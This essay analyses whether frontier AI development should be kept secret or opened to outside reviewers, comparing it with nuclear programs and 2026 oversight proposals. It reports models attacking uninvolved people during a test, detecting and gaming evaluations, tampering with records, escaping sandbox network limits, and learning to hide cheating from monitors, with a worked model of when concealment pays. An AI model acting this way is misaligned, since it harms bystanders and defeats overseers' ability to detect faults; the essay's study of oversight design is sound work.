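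These numbers are Kokotajlo's guesses, but arithmetic shows they are possible. Ten thousand outsiders would outnumber three dozen insiders by about 280 to one. If the outsiders spent an average of 5% of their working time on the models, they would do the work of 500 full-time researchers, about 14 times as much as the insiders.

The number of faults found does not rise in proportion to the effort spent looking, though. A single METR researcher found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in three weeks, so a secret project that admitted a few such people might lose much less than we would expect from the number of people it excludes. The staff of an open project would also have to sort through thousands of outside reports, many of them mistaken, at a time when Aschenbrenner expects the situation to change every week.

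Kokotajlo's point about who makes the decisions is harder to answer. Officials knew for years that older nuclear bombs were unsafe in a fire, and Soviet designers knew about the faults in their reactor, so more reviewers would not have told them much. His proposals would leave the final decisions with the same small group, as he admits, but outsiders would at least know what the group was deciding and could object.

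### Would rivals learn the secrets anyway?

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would speed up a dangerous race. He changed his mind partly because he now expects China to find out what American companies are doing even if they work in secret, as Soviet spies found out about the Manhattan Project.

Harris and Harris agree with him about the present. They advise assuming that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret American labs have, but they regard this as a reason to protect future secrets better. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, Hatz (2025) reports that Ord was less hopeful. Ord argued that key ideas would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

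Ideas are much harder to guard than weights. Harris and Harris say that one expert can pass a valuable training method to another in a ten-minute conversation. The weights of a large model can take terabytes, and a company can limit how fast anyone copies data out of its computers. A rival may therefore know what a model can do, and roughly how its developers trained it, without being able to run it.

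The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, has some evidence of how far behind the rivals are. It measured how well two Chinese models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, could carry out cyberattacks, and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

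The short gap does not show that anyone stole anything. The Chinese developers may have relied on their own research, published papers, or distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) explain in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that nobody has a reliable way to stop people from extracting information about a model through its public service. A project that released nothing would close off that route, so secrecy might protect its lead better than Kokotajlo assumes.

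### Would openness make them hurry?

Kokotajlo's other reason is that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so announcements will not speed them up. This is the weaker of his two assumptions, because in at least two earlier races a public demonstration spurred a rival in a way that intelligence reports had not. Stalin's spies had been reporting on the American bomb for years, but he gave his own project the highest priority only after Hiroshima. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to create NASA and a new military research agency within a year.

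Secrecy can also drive a race by letting each side imagine the worst about the other. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. A new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, about a tenth as many as the United States had. The analysts and officials who had spent years planning around the earlier prediction were among the best-informed people in the country. Few people could read the new estimate at first because its classification was more restrictive than Top Secret.

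These cases suggest that what a project publishes affects how its rivals respond. A report that a model had deceived its testers would give a rival a reason to be careful, while a report that it could do a year of research in a month would give the rival a reason to hurry. The public may need to know about both. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish both kinds of result, but his case is stronger for results like the deception finding.

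### How AI compares with the older programs

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons point out that AI is a general-purpose technology and that private companies develop it. Hatz replies that the differences can be instructive. Four of these differences affect how much a program loses by hiding its work.

| Program | Could theory predict the failure? | Could outsiders reproduce it? | Could a thief easily copy the product? | Who had the expertise? |
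|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at Oak Ridge | Yes, from published physics | Yes, by calculation | No, it took huge plants to make | Physicists in another compartment |
| The Chernobyl reactor | Partly; full computer models came late | Partly, once they had Soviet data | No | The designers and some foreign experts |
| Anthrax at Sverdlovsk | Partly, from old animal experiments | No, they needed evidence from the city | The bacterium yes, the weapon no | The army, but not the city's doctors |
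| NSA ciphers | Partly, for known kinds of attack | Yes, within days of publication | Yes, once the design was known | The NSA, and later universities too |
| Frontier AI | Rarely | Only with the model or a similar one | Yes, with access to the weights | Several companies, universities and government testers |

AI's lack of a theory probably matters most. In 1942 a few theorists in Berkeley could examine whether a bomb would set fire to the air because they already knew from physics how hot gas loses energy. Kokotajlo points out that no comparable "laws of cognition" connect the way developers train a large model to the goals it ends up with. Even rocket engineers, with well-understood physics and decades of measurements, keep losing test rockets to problems they did not foresee. AI developers have to find most faults by trying the model out, so they depend more than the Berkeley theorists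 did on how many people try it and in how many ways.

An incident in July 2026 shows what outsiders can do when they have access to the model. During a hacking test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then simulated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often behaved the same way, and models from other companies gave similar results.

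That last finding is mildly encouraging for supporters of secrecy. If models from different companies share faults, people who study public models may discover some of a secret model's faults. This would work less well as the secret model became more advanced relative to public ones, because its newest abilities could bring faults that no public model had.

Model weights are easy to copy, which is a strong argument for guarding them. The Soviet Union stole detailed bomb designs but still had to build reactors and plutonium plants, and did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who steals model weights needs only enough computers to run them. A stolen report of a failed safety test would not give the thief a working model, but a classification guide that marked everything from the project as Secret would protect the report as strictly as the weights.

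Protecting a model's weights also need not restrict employees who don't work with them directly. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research institute RAND, told Tschirhart and Stockton that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to the weights of the best model. Even at the highest of RAND's five security levels, only small groups would have to work in sealed rooms.

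### Can one project hold most of the talent?

A supporter of a national project can reply that outsiders matter less if most of the experts are inside. Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred might include a large share of the people who know how to train the best models. Merging the labs could even improve error checking. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic cannot currently inspect each other's unreleased models freely, but they could in a merged project that allowed open internal discussion, as Los Alamos did.

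AI labs would have less reason to look for each other's mistakes, since they would no longer be competitors. The government dealt with this problem in nuclear weapons by keeping two design laboratories, and it could do the same with AI. But if each team could see only its own part of the work, employing all the experts would not help much. Hatz cites an argument by Zaidi and Dafoe that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's ability to deliberate.

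Security vetting would exclude some talented researchers. Tschirhart and Stockton report that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and that background checks might be impossible to complete for many of them. Harris and Harris accept that the project would have to trade security against technical depth, and they propose a faster clearance process and wider use of a program that gives foreign scientists limited access. Some researchers with clearances might also choose not to join. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told Tschirhart and Stockton that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota, although Harris and Harris think many would put up with it because they see the work as a calling.

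People do not need to know how to build a model to notice when it goes wrong. A doctor may notice bad medical advice that an AI researcher would accept, and Hugging Face's staff noticed an attack that OpenAI's monitoring had missed. Few people outside the military ever handle a warhead, so nuclear programs lost little of this kind of help by being secret. A classified AI model could still have thousands of users in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. They would find some faults, but they would use the model for a narrower range of tasks than the public does and could not freely discuss what they found.

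Expertise does not guarantee high standards either. American nuclear researchers developed some of the first formal methods of risk analysis during the Cold War. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that evaluation of AI models for national security use is instead heading towards a race to the bottom, and that these models should meet the risk limits that already apply to other defence systems.

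### Models that suspect a test

Sandia's engineers burned circuit boards to see how the boards would fail, and they burned as they would have in a real crash. But an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Volkswagen's diesel cars offer a partial precedent. The company programmed them to recognise official emissions tests and run cleanly only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in 2014 by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. They could do that because anyone could get hold of the cars. The same behaviour could arise in an AI model from training, without anyone intending it.

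OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal a test, and a model that recognizes one may give the answers its testers expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use.

Testers can learn less from a good result when a model considers that it may be in a test, because it might have behaved well only for that reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the test. The public knows that this question is open because two separate organisations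 published their views, whereas the leaders of a classified project might hear only one answer.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also be more dangerous in real situations. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

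The obvious remedy is to watch models in real use as well as in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use, and audits that deliberately look for misbehaviour. A secret project could do all of this, but it would have less varied real use to watch and no outside researchers like the ones in West Virginia.

Secrecy does have one advantage. If developers publish their tests in detail, the descriptions may end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise the tests more easily. A company can avoid this without classification by keeping the test questions private.

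### AI reviewers in place of people

A secret project might try to make up for the lack of outside reviewers by running thousands of copies of an AI model to look for faults. The copies wouldn't need background checks or housing. If security officers let the model read every compartment, it could also detect faults that people restricted to one compartment would miss, such as one team's new solvent damaging another team's seals. The officers might well refuse, since anyone who stole or corrupted the model would have access to the whole project.

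AI can find mistakes that experts miss, as Anthropic's model did with the HAWK signature scheme. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main check on the agents companies use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. It argues that a developer should have to show, among other things, that its monitors cover all internal use, would catch a model acting against its developer, and can themselves be trusted.

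Developers may find this harder to show over time. Monitors typically read a model's actions and its written reasoning about them, and UK AISI's pre-release tests suggest that this evidence is becoming less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which gives the full results, says that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well. If a model justifies an attack with bad reasoning, as Mythos 5 did, a monitor that accepts the reasoning will let the attack through.

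Copies of one model also have the same blind spots. Ten thousand copies may be little better than one copy that reviews the work many times, so most of the gain Kokotajlo hopes for from numbers would disappear. A merged project could use models from several companies, which would help. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar faults in different companies' models, so those reviewers would not be fully independent.

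Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee that it will be corrected. An AI reviewer has no career to lose, so it might report bad news that a manager would soften. But the project's leaders could ignore the report. If the models kept reporting something inconvenient, the leaders could also retrain them until they stopped, which Strategic Air Command could not do with Sandia's engineers. Kokotajlo lists whether to do this among the decisions that the small group would face.

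## Can AI secrets be protected while outsiders still check for mistakes?

Daniel Kokotajlo and the supporters of a national AI project agree that model weights should be protected from theft, but they disagree about what else to hide. A developer also holds training methods, test scores, incident reports and safety cases, and an adversary would gain something different from each. A government that wanted both security and error detection could write a separate rule for each kind of information instead of classifying the whole project as Secret.

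### What an adversary gains and what a reviewer gains

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. *Setting a high standard for frontier*, an AI security proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, says extra training could do this quickly and cheaply, as researchers showed in 2023 with Meta's Llama 2. Publishing weights does help researchers find faults, because they can look inside the model as well as question it. But they can do much of this work on weaker public models or on the developer's own computers. Nobody can recall weights after publication, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards on such irreversible releases.

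A training method helps a rival catch up, and one expert can explain it to another in minutes. Reviewers rarely need the whole method, but they need a few facts about it. Charnock and colleagues propose asking developers to report the share of training process changes that a human expert reviews. Reviewers should also know whether the developer penalised the model in training for misbehaviour that a monitor caught, because this affects how far they can trust a low rate of detected misbehaviour.

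Opinions differ most about how openly to share capability results, which can help reviewers see which dangers to look for but can also show rivals how fast they need to move. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal test scores. Charnock and colleagues also want scores, after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, but they would give the public only a summary of how much computing power the company devotes to internal models. Auditors and regulators would get sensitive details in confidence, and the public might learn some of them after a short delay. The June executive order is more restrictive than either proposal because it classifies the government's process for testing hacking ability.

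An incident report can show an attacker how to repeat the failure. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, notes that a released software patch guides attackers to the flaw it repairs. AI models can use such information too. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents read the published paper and code behind their test to work out how it scored them. But if a company stays silent, others with the same fault don't know to look for it. Hochberg recounts that OpenAI's agents once took over an obscure German wiki forum as a message board, and that the company's leaders had reportedly known for weeks before the press revealed it.

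Safety cases are the hardest to sort, because a convincing one has to explain how the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a summary and showing the details to trusted outsiders. This protects the safeguards, but the public cannot check the part of the argument where a mistake would matter most.

The model weights and the exact way the monitors work need the strictest protection. A developer can show most other information to someone outside the project, though not always to everyone.

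### Five designs for outside checking

| Design | Who sees what | Who can stop work | Step it mainly repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety cases | Anyone can read the argument, without the most sensitive details | Only the developer | Noticing a mistake |
| Monitored access | Many outside researchers can use the model but not copy it | Only the developer | Noticing a mistake |
| Resident examiners | A few cleared people can see models, records and facilities | The government, if the law allows it | Getting a report to someone who understands it |
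| Incident reporting | An independent body sees what went wrong, and other developers get a warning | Nobody, unless the body also has that power | Warning others with the same fault |
| Safety features for a centralised project | The project's board, auditors and leaders see reports from technical staff | The board, the leaders or, in an emergency, the staff | Fixing the fault |

A developer might publish a safety case claiming that its internal model could not switch off its own monitoring without anyone noticing, and then give the evidence. Charnock and colleagues list questions that a developer could answer in such a document, such as how long the model works without a person steering it and whether staff have tried to make it fool its monitors. Even an outsider who has never seen the model could then raise a useful objection, for example that the tests lasted an hour although the model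 works alone for days, but the developer would be free to ignore it.

The developer also chooses the evidence. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that state laws requiring companies to publish their safety plans leave the companies "grading their own homework". It calls for an independent "crash test" of each model, with the Commerce Department's testing centre helping to decide how much risk is acceptable. That centre may not be independent enough, since the government has reportedly asked its staff to answer informally to a White House office.

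Good tests may not be ready either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI*, a critique of a plan OpenAI published in June, says the necessary evaluation methods and certified assessors do not exist yet and will take years to develop. It warns against overriding state AI laws before then.

With monitored access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and outside researchers send the model tasks, while software records what they do. Outside auditors usually see only a model's answers. Hochberg thinks they need deeper access, which could mean running their own detectors on the model's internal activity without downloading the model. Each extra account gives a thief another way in, and some researchers might misuse a model that is good at hacking. A developer could start with a few hundred people and add more as it learned to spot abuse. The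 researchers would also need permission to publish what they found, as Matt Blaze had when he tested the Clipper chip. Otherwise, the developer could ignore their reports.

### Examiners inside the companies

Most of the 2026 proposals rely on giving a few people extensive access. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors and has begun working with such evaluators.

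The November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give reviewers more time to find faults in the first model before they could spread to its successor.

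*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a three-part proposal published anonymously in November, would make federal employees the evaluators. Agencies responsible for standards, nuclear laboratories, defence, intelligence and health would first agree on a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards each level requires, and publish the scale within six months. Teams of examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check the safeguards while the models were still being developed. The proposal compares these examiners to the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories.

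Publishing the scale would let outsiders criticise the rules even though they could not see the models. But the examiners would look only at national security, so they might not pursue a fault that made a model give bad medical advice. The document does not say whether an examiner could halt a training run. That matters because the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only make recommendations, and known dangers have lasted a long time under its oversight.

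In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would rely on private assessors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that its duties depend on a developer's size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit.
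- A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed organisation to assess it continuously. About five companies are that large.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

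Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company can usually replace an auditor it hires, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

### Who checks the government's tests?

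The NSA has a different conflict of interest. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the June order lets the agency's director set the classified standard and also decide which models meet it. If the standard is wrong, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to notice.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't take money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Separately, the standards agency NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to a model, so a rejected company could tell whether officials had followed their own rules.

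This would repair part of the process without declassifying the tests. The research centres would be independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the government, because they rely on defence agencies for work. A centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. Adding a few university experts with security clearances would make the reviewers less alike.

Two essays on the legal website Just Security make a broader case for outside checks. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues for independent oversight as people begin to see advanced AI as a strategic national asset rather than ordinary commercial software. That shift could also tempt a government to classify AI. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that a government can constrain AI development in ways that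 independent auditors can verify.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that a leading company wants rules it can easily meet and its competitors can't.

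Critics can point to the details of a bill that Anthropic drafted. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was at stake, and only the Commerce Department could effectively stop a model. A company might find it easier to win over one department than several.

But the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act would fall on the biggest companies and spare their smaller rivals. Anthropic would also take a risk by letting evaluators see what its employees see. OpenAI supports independent assessment too. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release. Companies can have selfish reasons for supporting a useful rule, so it makes more sense to judge each rule by who pays the examiners, what the examiners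 can see and whether they can stop work.

Capture can also happen slowly, after a good law has passed. An examiner who spends years in the same building as the developers may come to share their assumptions or hope to work for them. Moving examiners between companies would reduce this risk and let them recognise faults they have seen elsewhere.

### Safety features for a centralised project

If the government merged the companies into one secret project, most outside checks would disappear and the project would need strong internal ones. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes seven internal checks in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* but takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea.

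Technical staff would have to report on a model at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever it showed an ability from a list of dangerous abilities. The reports would go to the leaders, an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe. Staff would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to require a pause, to give the leaders time to respond.

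Urgent warnings could go through a system like CRITIC, which alerts the president and other senior officials to immediate threats. In its first year, around 1960, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster delivery would have helped in Sverdlovsk, but it would have done little for Roy Woodruff, because his director preferred that he not send his letters.

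Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a dissent channel in which someone else presents a worried employee's case so that the employee stays anonymous. The channel would have to resolve disagreements as well as record them. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or forbid training a new model or expanding its permissions, and the project would have to present a safety case before each new stage.

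This board would be stronger than the watchdog in Harris and Harris's plan, who would report to the people trying to win the race. But it would still depend on what the staff noticed, and its members would need clearances from the same government that wanted the project to succeed. Congress could require some members to come from outside the AI and defence industries and give the board its own budget to repeat important tests.

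### When a fix only hides the fault

An incident report is not much use if the developer wrongly believes the problem is fixed. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, argues that a common kind of fix can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. Developers train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and they may withhold the reward when a monitor catches it cheating. Cheating that the monitor misses still earns the reward, so training can favour it, much as the immune system can favour tumour cells it fails to recognise.

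In Hochberg's mathematical model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that a task is impossible. Suppose that success, real or faked, earns 1 point. Cheating costs 0.05 points in effort, and concealing it costs another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating. On average, the agent then earns:

- 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.05 points from open cheating
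- 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.80 points from concealed cheating
- nothing from honest work, if the task is impossible

Training will therefore push the agent towards concealed cheating on impossible tasks. The penalty alone would prevent this only if the monitor caught more than 90% of concealed cheating.

The penalty works better on tasks that the agent expects to solve. If honest work reduces its score by 0.1 points and the agent thinks a task has probability *w* of being impossible, it expects to earn 0.9 × (1 − *w*) on average by working honestly. This is more than 0.80 when *w* is below about 11%, so the agent will work honestly on those tasks and conceal its cheating on the rest.

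The July incident involved many tasks of the second kind. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. This fits the idea that agents misbehave more when they think a task is impossible. It does not show that penalties had taught the agents to hide, and Hochberg notes that the agents openly discussed tampering with their records.

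Developers have better options than only penalizing cheating. They can fix the flaw that let the agent earn rewards by cheating, so that even undetected cheating earns nothing. They can also reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, and check enough of these reports to discourage false ones. The timing of this reward may matter. When Hochberg simulated a single network learning many tasks, honest reports often failed to replace concealed cheating if the reward for them came too late, but nearly always replaced it if they were rewarded from the start of training.

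Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which other researchers had penalised two small language models whenever a detector found signs of deception. The models wrote code that had to pass a visible test, and the researchers then checked it with hidden tests. Of these runs, 119 ended with a low deception score, but in 75 of those, the code's success rate was more than 10 percentage points lower when the hidden tests counted too. A second check, which applied the detector to an unaltered copy of the model, removed 52 of the 119 runs. Of the 67 that passed both checks, 33 still had a gap of more than 10 points.

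These results are good evidence that a low score from a monitor does not prove a model is behaving well. They do not show that penalties make concealment more common, since gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 46 of 86 runs with the weakest penalty but only 13 of 90 with the strongest. A gap can also come from bad code rather than deliberate cheating. Nobody has measured the mathematical model's costs and detection rates for a frontier system.

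Even so, the possibility of concealment affects what an incident report should contain. Hochberg wants developers to tell an independent body how long they took to discover the failure and trace its source, what they changed, and whether the change penalised the behaviour or removed its cause. They should also say whether a monitor not used in training confirmed the fix. The report should leave out details that would help a model evade the monitors. No existing body seems to have both the access and the authority to collect such reports from every developer.

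OpenAI already takes some of these precautions. It says it leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a model's behaviour, so that training does not teach the model to evade the monitors. But it is expanding the software that grades how a model completed a task, which could act as a penalty. An outside reviewer would need to know about both practices to interpret a fall in detected cheating.

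### One incident, followed to its correction

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its test environment's network restrictions and contacted an outside service. Suppose a similar agent learns to copy answers from an outside server on 200 of every 1,000 practice tasks, all of them impossible to solve honestly. The training team's monitor catches 180 of the 200 cases.

In a fully classified and compartmentalised project, the team adds a penalty for cheating. A month later, the agent still cheats on 200 of every 1,000 tasks but disguises it, so the monitor flags only 20 and the manager reports that cheating has fallen by almost 90%. A network engineer in another compartment notices strange traffic but cannot read the training records, so she does not connect the two. The server's owner discovers the intrusion but does not know who is responsible. A second laboratory that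 uses the same practice tasks never hears about the problem. Even OpenAI, which was not working under such rules, realised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

Now suppose the project has a resident examiner who can read all its records and halt training. The network engineer shows her the traffic, she matches it to the training records, and she stops the run. The team proposes a penalty and tries it on a copy of the agent. The examiner checks the result with a second monitor that the team has never used in training. It catches 60% of the disguised cheating. The team's monitor flags 20 cases per 1,000 tasks, but hers flags 120, so she rejects the fix.

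The team then blocks the route to the server, removes the impossible tasks it can find, and rewards the agent for reporting any that remain. In the next trial, both monitors flag almost nothing, and hidden tests show the agent's answers are genuine. The examiner lets training resume and sends a report to an incident body, which warns the other laboratory about the practice tasks without describing her monitor.

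She could still be wrong. If the agent had learned to fool both monitors, their results would match and she might approve a faulty model. If her monitor raised more false alarms than the other, she might halt an expensive training run unnecessarily. She would need to test both monitors on known examples before relying on the difference between them.

A classified project could do almost all of this if its rules let one person read both sets of records and stop the work. Warning the other laboratory would be harder, because its engineers might lack clearances or work for an ally. Somebody would have to decide in advance which facts about an accident can leave the project, or officials could argue for months before sending the warning.
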